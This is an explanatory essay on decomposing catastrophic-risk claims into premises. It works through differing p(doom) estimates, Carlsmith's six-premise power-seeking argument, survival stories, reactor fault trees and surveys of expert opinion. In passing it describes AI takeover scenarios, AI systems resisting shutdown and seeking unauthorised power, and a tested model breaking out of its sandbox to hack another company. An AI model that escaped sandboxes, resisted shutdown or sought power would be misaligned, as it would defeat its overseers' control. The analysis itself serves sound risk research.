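# Breaking catastrophic risk claims into premises to find where experts agree

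## Why a single probability does not show where experts agree

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths. Experts on nuclear war, reactor accidents, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) all make claims about such risks. A claim like "advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe" depends on several premises, which are smaller claims that help support the conclusion and that a person can accept or reject separately. Decomposition means rewriting one risk claim as a set of premises that, if true, would make it true or likely. Experts who reject the conclusion may still accept most of the premises, but asking them only about the conclusion would not show this.

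Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ very widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares two estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. An accident that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance at 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, puts it below 1%, which Field rounds down to "effectively zero". LeCun still professed "zero concerns" about human extinction in October 2026, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

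The two men may still agree about some things, even though one gives a probability of 99% and the other less than 1%.

### What a headline figure refers to

People casually call such a figure a "p(doom)", but they do not all mean the same event by "doom". In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), published separate probabilities for different outcomes. He put 22% on an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* divides the 22% into 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by systems that AI builds. It divides the 20%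 into 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. "Christiano's p(doom)" could therefore mean 20%, 22% or 46%, and the highest figure is more than twice the lowest.

A person's estimate of catastrophic risk can also depend on the date it covers. A commenter on King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) describes people who think that today's language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks), but that AGI will probably be hard to align. Such a person may give a high probability of catastrophe by 2100 and a low one by 2030.

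A probability also depends on the conditions it assumes. Christiano's 15% already allows for the efforts people will make to prevent a takeover; he said his figure would be more like 50% if nobody made any. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that he also called the risk from today's models low. The two statements are consistent because the first concerns systems that do not exist yet, but a headline that quoted only one of them could make him look like an alarmist or a sceptic.

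If everyone gives a probability for the same event, date and condition, their figures are comparable, but they still don't show how anyone arrived at them. A participant in the online discussion *Yudkowsky on don't use p(doom)* imagines two people at a party who each have a set of numbers and tell each other only the average. Both say "seven" and go home thinking they agree, whereas before they spoke they at least knew they were ignorant of each other's views. The two sets of numbers may not overlap at all.

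### Two premises and three experts

A little arithmetic makes the party story exact. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Take two premises:

- A: within ten years, developers build AI systems that outperform the best human experts at research, strategy and persuasion.
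- B: those systems cause an existential catastrophe.

To give a conditional probability for B, an expert has to suppose that A has come true, however unlikely he thinks it, and say how probable B would then be. The chain rule of probability combines the two answers:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability of B has to be estimated given A. Someone who thinks A is improbable will also give B a low unconditional probability, because B cannot happen without A, and multiplying that number by P(A) counts the same doubt twice. A third premise C adds another factor, P(C given A and B), and each further premise adds one in the same way. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises.

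Now ask three experts.

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Expert 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Experts 1 and 2 both report 9%, but they disagree about both A and B. On each premise, one gives a probability of 0.1 and the other gives 0.9. Experts 1 and 3 give the same probability for A, even though they report 9% and 81% overall.

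Real people hold views like these. Expert 1 resembles the optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), who say that even the strongest future AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, so people could easily stop the most dangerous attempts. Expert 2 resembles people who expect little from language models but a lot of trouble from whatever comes after them.

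The first two experts would respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose that A turns out to be true in a few years. Expert 1 moves from 9% to 10%, while expert 2 moves from 9% to 90% and now agrees with expert 3, with whom he once seemed to have nothing in common. A question is a crux for someone if its answer would substantially change their credence in the conclusion. Whether A will come true is a crux for expert 2 but not for expert 1. An argument or an experiment about B could change expert 1's estimate more.

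A high probability also reveals more about an expert's view of each premise than a low one does. A conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts, so an expert who gives 99% to "A and B" must give at least 99% to A and at least 99% to B given A. An expert who gives less than 1% may think A nearly certain and B given A very improbable, or the reverse, or may have moderate doubts about each of ten premises. It is therefore most important to break an estimate into premises when it is low.

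All of this assumes a single pathway, meaning one sequence of events that leads to the catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) distinguishes five, according to who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. With several pathways, the chain rule gives the probability of each one, and the total is their sum only if no two can occur together. Christiano's 15% and 7% add up to 22% because he defined the second case as one in which the first has not happened. Several pathways also loosen the constraint on the pessimist, who can be nearly sure of disaster while doubting each particular pathway.

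*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which classifies the premises in podcast debates, compares what LeCun and Yampolskiy each said in his own interview. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether the world could recover from a failure. LeCun expects a population of well-behaved AI systems to contain the bad ones, while Yampolskiy holds that an existential failure allows no second attempt. LeCun also doubts an earlier step in the argument. Speaking in Paris in September 2026, he denied that language models are a viable path to human-like intelligence, as reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He therefore rejects something like A, for the present technology,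 and something like B. An estimate of "below 1%" would have been compatible with either doubt alone.

### Five types of premise

The kind of claim experts disagree about also determines what could end the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types.

| Premise type | Example about AI | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | AI agents under test have broken into another company's systems. | Data |
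| Forecast | AI capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace. | Waiting, and revising as evidence comes in |
| Cause | Training a system to pursue long-term goals makes it resist shutdown. | Experiment |
| Definition | A permanent loss of human control counts as doom even if nobody dies. | Translation into shared terms |
| Value | No gain in wealth could justify a 1% chance of extinction. | Negotiation |

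People easily mistake a dispute about causes for a dispute about facts. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI made the hack public. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames such incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies run their tests. His explanation assumes that the incidents happened. Those who worry about losing control of AI see the same events as an early case of what they fear, a system doing something dangerous in pursuit of a goal it was given. Another year of incident reports would not decide between the two readings, but an experiment might. Researchers could put the same agents into sandboxes of varying tightness and count both attempted and successful escapes. If LeCun's explanation is complete, tighter sandboxes should solve the problem. If agents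 keep trying to escape however tight the sandbox is, something in the agents needs explaining too.

Disagreements over definitions can be easy to resolve, provided that somebody notices them. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers what they counted as doom. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count human disempowerment. The sample is too small and self-selected to show what experts in general mean by the word, but it does show that people who debate the subject use it in different senses. Two of them could expect the same future and still report very different probabilities of doom. Dropping the word would avoid this problem if people were instead asked for a separate probability for each event: most people die, everyone dies, or humans survive but permanently lose control.

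More data will not do much to settle disagreements over value premises. Two people may agree on every probability and still disagree about how much risk is worth running for cheaper medicine or faster economic growth. They can bargain, or look for a policy that both can accept for different reasons.

Ordinary sentences often mix different types of claim. In Field's survey of 111 people, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. A person can consistently hold both views, because "overstated" compares the risk with what other people say about it, while "should be concerned" is a judgment about what researchers owe the public. Only about one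 in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts at large, but the overlap still shows that the two statements are not opposite ends of one scale.

### Agreement, accuracy and testability

Experts agree on a premise when they give it similar credences, even if those credences are poorly founded. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Hinton and Hubinger therefore roughly agree. Their agreement should give an outsider more confidence in the figure if they reached it independently, because two people who have read the same arguments for years may share the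 same mistake.

Judging a forecaster's accuracy requires a track record. Weather forecasters build one by giving thousands of probabilities and comparing them with what happened. Superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, build theirs in much the same way. No one can build such a record on human extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. A survey of premises does not remove this difficulty, but some premises can be checked before the conclusion can, and forecasters can build a record on those.

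A premise is testable if observations available before the catastrophe could make it clearly more or less likely, regardless of who believes it. The premise that AI agents will try to disable their own monitoring in laboratory tests is easy to test. The premise that a system far more capable than humans will go on behaving well once it no longer needs them is much harder to test, because the decisive observation would come when it was too late to correct a wrong answer. Experts can agree completely on a premise that no one can check and argue for years over one that a laboratory could test next month. Their agreement does not show that a premise is true, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about whether the premises in their study are sound.

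People use premise-level answers for different purposes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reviews the evidence claim by claim, so readers can see which steps of the argument have experimental support and which have little support besides reasoning. Koçak and colleagues write mainly for policymakers and undecided members of the public; they do not expect the disputants to change their minds. Critch and Tsimerman want to answer people in policy debates who ask "but how?" Their five pathways are useful to legislators because a law against malicious individuals would not prevent a disaster that nobody intends. Safety researchers use conditional estimates to choose what to work on. One participant in the discussion of p(doom) said that he constantly thinks about how likely a takeover is if AI systems scheme against their developers, if they do not, or if a responsible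 company leads its rivals by three years.

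## Writing the claim as a set of premises

Someone has to write down the parts of a risk claim before experts can assess them. The procedure has six steps, illustrated here with the claim "There will probably be a nuclear catastrophe."

1. Fix the outcome and the date. "Nuclear catastrophe" could mean the loss of one city or the end of civilisation. A usable version is: by the end of 2050, a nuclear war kills at least 100 million people.
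2. Work backwards from the outcome and list what has to happen first. So many people are unlikely to die unless many warheads explode over cities. That is unlikely unless two nuclear powers escalate, and they can't escalate until one of them uses a weapon.
3. Turn the list round so that it runs forward in time, and make each premise conditional on the earlier ones. "Nuclear powers will escalate" becomes "if one nuclear power uses a nuclear weapon against another, the other will reply in kind".
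4. Give each premise a threshold. "Many warheads" becomes "at least 100 warheads".
5. Label each premise by type: present fact, forecast, cause, definition or value.
6. Check that the premises together yield the conclusion.

The last step is to check the premises in both directions. The writer first supposes that every premise is true and looks for a way the outcome could still not happen. For example, 100 warheads over cities might kill 30 million people, so the list needs another premise about the number of deaths. The writer then supposes that the outcome has happened and asks whether any premise could have been false. Fifty warheads might set enough cities on fire for the smoke to dim the sun and cause a famine that kills 100 million people, so the threshold of 100 warheads is too high. The product of the credences will be too high if a premise is missing, and too low if the catastrophe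 could happen without one of the premises, because the product then leaves out some of the pathways.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did most of this for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in April 2021. The outcome he chose is an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems seeking power over humans in ways nobody intended. He picked 2070 partly to remind readers that many of them should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

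Carlsmith concentrated on power because it is useful for almost any goal. A system that plans well and has a goal will usually do better with more money and computing power, and it can't achieve that goal if someone switches it off. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a melted-down reactor, whose contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

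The argument concerns only systems with three properties, which Carlsmith abbreviates as APS:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
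- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the world around it.

His definition excludes a thermostat, which does not plan, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which plans but models only the game. It also excludes a language model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one, unless the model writes the plan to advance an objective of its own. By contrast, a strategically aware system could predict the consequences of resisting a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could, and would use that prediction in its planning.

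Carlsmith then gives each premise a credence, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The table shortens his wording and adds each premise's type and a running product of the credences.

| Premise, by 2070 | Main type | Credence given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | Forecast | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | Forecast | 80% | 52% |
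| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Cause | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | Forecast | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | Forecast | 40% | 5.4% |
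| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | Value | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the feasibility of APS systems comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on several Open Philanthropy studies. He thought anything below 10% would be "weirdly confident".

His 80% for incentives rests mainly on how useful planning and awareness would be for the work people want AI to do. The remaining 20% covers worlds where collections of specialised systems do that work without amounting to an APS system. He uses "incentive" in a slightly unusual sense. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones efficiently, there is an incentive to build flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer ones that don't burn.

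Carlsmith gave 40% to the premise about the relative difficulty of building safe systems, which he was least sure how to think about. A system meets the standard if it never seeks power in unintended ways on the inputs it meets in use, even if it would do so on inputs it never meets. Developers could try to achieve this by shaping the system's objectives, limiting its abilities or controlling its circumstances. He expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, unless systems successfully pretended to be safer than they were. But he expected competition to tempt some developers to release systems they knew might be unsafe.

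By the figures he cites, a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than that of Chernobyl. He gave damage on that scale a 65% probability. He reasoned that smaller accidents would probably come first and might provoke an adequate response, and that companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake. He gave only a 40% probability that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the disempowerment of nearly everyone, because the world might still respond effectively. He gave a 95% probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though he said he had not thought very much about this.

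Multiplying the six credences gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. Changing one credence at a time shows how much each premise matters to the result. Someone who agreed with him about everything except the difficulty of building safe systems and gave that 80% instead of 40% would get 10%. Someone who was certain that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe would get 5.4%, so further argument for that premise would hardly change the total.

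Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release one by accident. He also warned readers not to rely on the numbers. With high-end inputs the result was about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

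Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the premises as unconditional claims and gives each a descriptive label, such as "Possibility" for the first. This suits a critic who wants to examine the premises one at a time, but probabilities assigned to unconditional claims cannot simply be multiplied. Suppose a reader took each premise to mean "this happens, and so does everything before it". Carlsmith's credences would then be the figures in the last column (65%, 52%, 20.8% and so on), and the final 5.1% would already be the probability that all six premises hold. Multiplying all six figures would count the early doubts again at every step and give about 1 in 38,000 instead of about 1 in 19.

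### Why the estimate doubled

By March 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. In a talk published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said he had become more worried, especially about premises 2 to 5, but had not settled on new figures. He had also begun to suspect that his format lowered the final probability, because someone unwilling to be confident about any premise will get a lower product from a longer list, and the list's length is partly arbitrary.

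The estimate could have doubled without a large change on any one premise. Raising the credence in strong incentives from 80% to 95%, in the difficulty of safe systems from 40% to 48%, in trillion-dollar damage from 65% to 77%, and in disempowerment from 40% to 48% would take the total from 5.1% to 10.4%. Carlsmith did not give these higher credences, but they show why a doubled estimate is weak evidence that someone has changed his mind about any particular premise. Finding out what changed requires the new credences as well as the new total.

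In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had come to give less weight to his gut feeling that doom was unlikely. Newer language models had felt surprising to him even when he had explicitly expected them to improve that fast, and he concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected information he already had. A change like that could raise several credences at once without a new argument about any premise.

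### Two premises and four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, covers the same ground with a much shorter argument. It has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, so the paper classifies the ways humanity could survive by which premise fails.

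| Survival story | What saves humanity | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. | AI becomes extremely powerful |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make it so. | AI becomes extremely powerful |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. | Powerful AI destroys humanity |
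| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that have destructive goals. | Powerful AI destroys humanity |

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese laid on top of each other. Each slice has holes, but a disaster has to pass through a hole in every one, so humanity needs only one story to come true. To estimate the risk, they suppose that the earlier layers have failed and ask how likely the next is to hold:

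P(catastrophe) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(no alignment, given both) × P(no oversight, given all three)

Taking the layers in order also avoids counting the same averted catastrophe twice. Humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway, and it would be unclear whether the ban or the technical difficulty prevented the catastrophe. The calculation credits the ban only in worlds where the research would otherwise have succeeded.

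Someone who gives each of the four layers an even chance of working, assuming the earlier ones have failed, puts the chance that all four fail at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. An optimist who wants the total below 1% needs to give each layer a little over a 68% chance of working. That takes more confidence than it may seem, because each figure is conditional on all the earlier layers having failed. In a world where governments could not agree on a ban, companies may also cut corners on oversight, and the optimist has to allow for that when giving oversight 68%.

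The survival stories put a question to sceptics that Carlsmith's list does not. A sceptic can go down a list of premises and call each one speculative. Cappelen and colleagues want him to say what will save humanity instead, and they raise a difficulty for every answer:

- A technical plateau has to explain why progress will stop despite the money and talent going into AI.
- A ban has to hold although every country and company would gain from breaking it.
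- Alignment has to survive competition for resources, and the systems' likely objection to human plans to control them.
- Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

Sorted this way, LeCun's idea that a population of well-behaved AI systems would keep the bad ones in check is an oversight story. His doubts about language models are only a partial argument for a technical plateau, because Cappelen and colleagues are considering the next few thousand years, and somebody may find another method in that time.

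That time frame is one reason not to compare an estimate made this way with Carlsmith's 5%. Another is that the two cover different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems govern but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives, which Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment could well include. A technical plateau, as they define it, also has to rule out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity, a danger Carlsmith leaves out.

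Carlsmith's appendix gives an intermediate version of his argument with three premises: it becomes possible to build APS systems (65%); safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%); and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. He also restates the three premises as ways things could turn out fine, and gets about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he produced all the numbers himself and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Asking different people about each version would be a better test.

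### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers who assessed nuclear reactors in the 1970s faced a similar problem. No power reactor in the United States had yet had a serious core meltdown, so they could not estimate the risk by counting meltdowns. A core can also melt for many different reasons, and a single chain of premises could not cover them all, so the engineers used two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as the break of a large cooling pipe, and moves forward. It splits in two at each safety system, according to whether the system works or fails, and every path through the tree ends in a particular outcome. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a loss of electric power, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Gates join the causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, so the chain rule gives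 their joint probability. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 minus the probability that none occurs:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Here is a small fault tree, with invented numbers, for the power supply of a reactor's emergency systems. The systems need both alternating current for the pumps and direct current for the controls.

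- Emergency systems lose power (OR gate)
  - Direct current fails: 0.001
  - Alternating current fails (AND gate)
    - The public grid fails: 0.1
    - The plant's own generators fail, given that the grid has failed: 0.05

The AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The OR gate then gives 1 − 0.995 × 0.999, or about 0.006.

That number goes into an event tree. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. If the power fails, which has a probability of 0.006, the core melts. If the power holds, the core still melts if the cooling pumps fail, which happens 1 time in 100. The probability of a meltdown after a break is therefore 0.006 + 0.994 × 0.01, or about 0.016, and the yearly risk of a meltdown from a broken pipe is about 1 in 63,000.

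Now suppose that the grid usually fails in violent storms, and that the same storms flood the generators half the time. The generators' conditional probability of failure rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the yearly risk becomes about 1 in 17,000, nearly four times as high. The tree diagram stays the same, so an engineer who had measured the generators' failure rate in good weather would draw it correctly but underestimate the risk.

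The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used these methods in its 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of about five in either direction.

The Commission later appointed a group of outside experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In their 1978 *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis and colleagues approved of the trees and wanted regulators to use them more widely. But they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. They pointed to thin data, weak statistical methods, and the difficulty of quantifying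 human behaviour and failures with a common cause, like the storm. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable record for power-seeking AI systems, so the margins of error on an AI tree should be even wider. But the reactor study suggests that experts can agree on the diagram while disagreeing about every number in it, and a diagram they all accept is already useful for finding where they disagree.

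Barrett and Baum brought fault trees to AI in *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis* (2017). Their top event is a catastrophe from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect. They focus on AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. The conditions beneath the top event concern both the system itself and how people develop and manage it. They add influence diagrams, which show where a decision could change the chance of an event. They took the structure from the published literature and offered it as a foundation for later estimates, so readers can dispute a gate before considering any estimate.

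More recent work covers more kinds of catastrophe, but in less formal diagrams. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. He counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as catastrophic. For each risk he names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of an example scenario. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. He treats the capability as the hazard because the same knowledge could also be used for medical research.

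Chin's flowcharts have no probabilities, and he says they are not meant to represent the risks quantitatively. They are more useful for finding places to intervene. To find where experts disagree, someone would have to turn the arrows into conditional premises and add thresholds.

Pathways that involve feedback fit badly into any tree. Chin separates risks that unfold in a line from these, in which small failures make each other worse. For example, competition between companies might weaken safety testing, and the resulting accidents might make each company more desperate to catch up. Ordinary event and fault trees have no arrow that leads back to an earlier step. An analyst can unroll the loop into rounds, so that weak testing in 2028 leads to accidents in 2029 and weaker testing in 2030, but the tree soon becomes too large for anyone to answer questions about it.

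### How many premises, and in what shape

A short list of premises is easier to put to busy people and easier for them to keep in mind. To give a credence for the fifth premise, they have to imagine a world in which the first four are true, which Carlsmith points out is hard to do properly. People who don't manage it will treat the premises as less connected than they are. A longer list can also lower the overall probability just by being longer, and Carlsmith came to suspect that his own list did this. But he warns that a short list can hide how many things have to go wrong. "Powerful AI will destroy humanity" looks like one claim, although it assumes failures of design, testing, regulation and emergency response.

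A premise is most worth splitting when someone accepts one half and rejects the other, or when different evidence bears on each. In its appendix, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* matches Carlsmith's premises to its own, closely related claims. It separates the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals from the claim that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4 combine the two, since both are about systems that seek power because their objectives are flawed. Separating the claims is useful if someone expects many AI systems to develop such goals but few of them to seek power, but it only makes the questionnaire longer if everyone who accepts one claim also accepts the other.

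A chain of premises works when every plausible route to the catastrophe passes through the same steps. Carlsmith thought that his premises captured his main uncertainties, and that he would feel much less worried if he learned that one of them was false. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that the breakdown treats catastrophe as something that needs every step to go wrong. He preferred to start from the goal, a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, and ask how humanity could reach it. He likened his worry to that of Nate Soares, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, who thought it might be more natural to describe the risk as a set of alternatives. On that view, the world has to avoid many different failures, and avoiding one still leaves the others.

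A chain can include some alternatives without becoming a full tree. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentives to build APS systems even once it was possible, and he didn't follow that branch further. It accounts for 13% (0.65 × 0.20) of the futures he considered. Suppose that in 5% of those futures somebody builds the systems anyway, perhaps out of curiosity, and a catastrophe follows. The branch would then add 0.65 percentage points, for a total of about 5.8%. That increase is within the point or two that Carlsmith would have added for scenarios outside his premises, but giving this scenario its own estimate lets experts dispute the 5% directly.

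This kind of patching is not enough if experts fear quite different things. An expert who worries about engineered pandemics and one who worries about AI takeover could both give a low credence to every premise in Carlsmith's chain that mentions power-seeking, and they would wrongly appear to agree on the questionnaire. An OR gate at the top, with a separate chain for each pathway, would show the difference, but it would also double the number of questions, and fewer people would answer them all.

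### A bad premise and its repair

Carlsmith said his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, where people bet on whether something will happen and must later agree on whether it did. The premise about building safe systems uses the phrase "much harder" without a threshold, so two people who disagree about it may be interpreting it differently. Carlsmith thought the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 was less ambiguous than some of the steps leading to it. He invited others to write better versions of the premises.

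Many premises are worse than his, such as "AI systems will become misaligned and start seizing power." This combines two claims, one about the systems' goals and one about their actions, and gives no date. "Start seizing power" could describe a chatbot that persuades someone not to shut it down during a laboratory test, or an army of machines that surrounds a parliament. An expert who gives the premise a 30% probability could be thinking of either.

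A repaired version might read:

- By the end of 2040, at least one widely used AI system pursues a goal that its developers did not intend, and goes on pursuing it after they have tried to retrain it.
- If so, by the end of 2045 such systems acquire money, computing power or access that nobody authorised, and together cause at least $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars.

An independent investigation could settle the first premise, about goals, long before any catastrophe. The second is harder to check in advance, but people who dispute it are now at least disagreeing about the same event. Both premises are forecasts, but the first also depends on a causal claim about how well retraining works, which laboratories can test on today's systems.

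Carlsmith noted that very precise premises can leave out some of the scenarios that worried people. For example, AI systems might gain control of a government through bribery and good advice, without doing a trillion dollars' worth of measurable damage. The repaired premise would then be false even though events were leading to a disaster. Adding "or gain control of a national government" to the threshold would cover that case, provided that the writer also explains how an investigator could tell control from influence.

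## Choosing whom to ask and wording the questions

The result also depends on who judges the premises. In the best-known example, from climate science, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey in 2009 of 3,146 Earth scientists, about 31% of those they had invited. They asked separately whether average global temperatures have risen from pre-1800 levels and whether human activity is a significant factor in the change.

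| | Temperatures have risen | Human activity is a significant factor |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 90% | 82% |
| Active climate specialists | 96% (76 of 79) | 97% (75 of 77) |

The specialists were respondents who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Agreement among them was 6 percentage points higher than among all respondents on the first premise and 15 points higher on the second. Only 47% of economic geologists, who study ores and fuels, accepted the second. Earth scientists therefore disagreed much more about the cause of the warming than about whether it had happened.

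Krista Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey in 2021 with a stronger claim, that the Earth is getting warmer mostly because of human activity. Of the 2,780 Earth scientists who answered, 91% agreed. Agreement was 98.7% among the 153 whose climate expertise the researchers had independently confirmed, and 100% among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years.

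Specialists on AI risk are harder to identify. They could be the people who build AI systems or the people who study how those systems might go wrong. A survey of AI safety researchers alone will probably find more concern, partly because people who are already worried choose to work on safety. A student can take up climate science without any view on what is warming the planet, whereas few people would devote a career to preventing an AI catastrophe they thought impossible.

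Some panels are deliberately narrow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, 269 of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Such a panel is well qualified to rank risks against each other, but its answers can't show how common concern is among AI researchers in general.

### Nine statements about AI

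Field surveyed 111 people, including several kinds of expert, so the groups can be compared. Most of his 1,090 invitations went to authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 went to PhD students. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that also supported his survey.

Field built his questions from 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates presented AI experts with arguments for existential risk. He used the language model Claude to extract the experts' objections and counterarguments, then rewrote the top nine as statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

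| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
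| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

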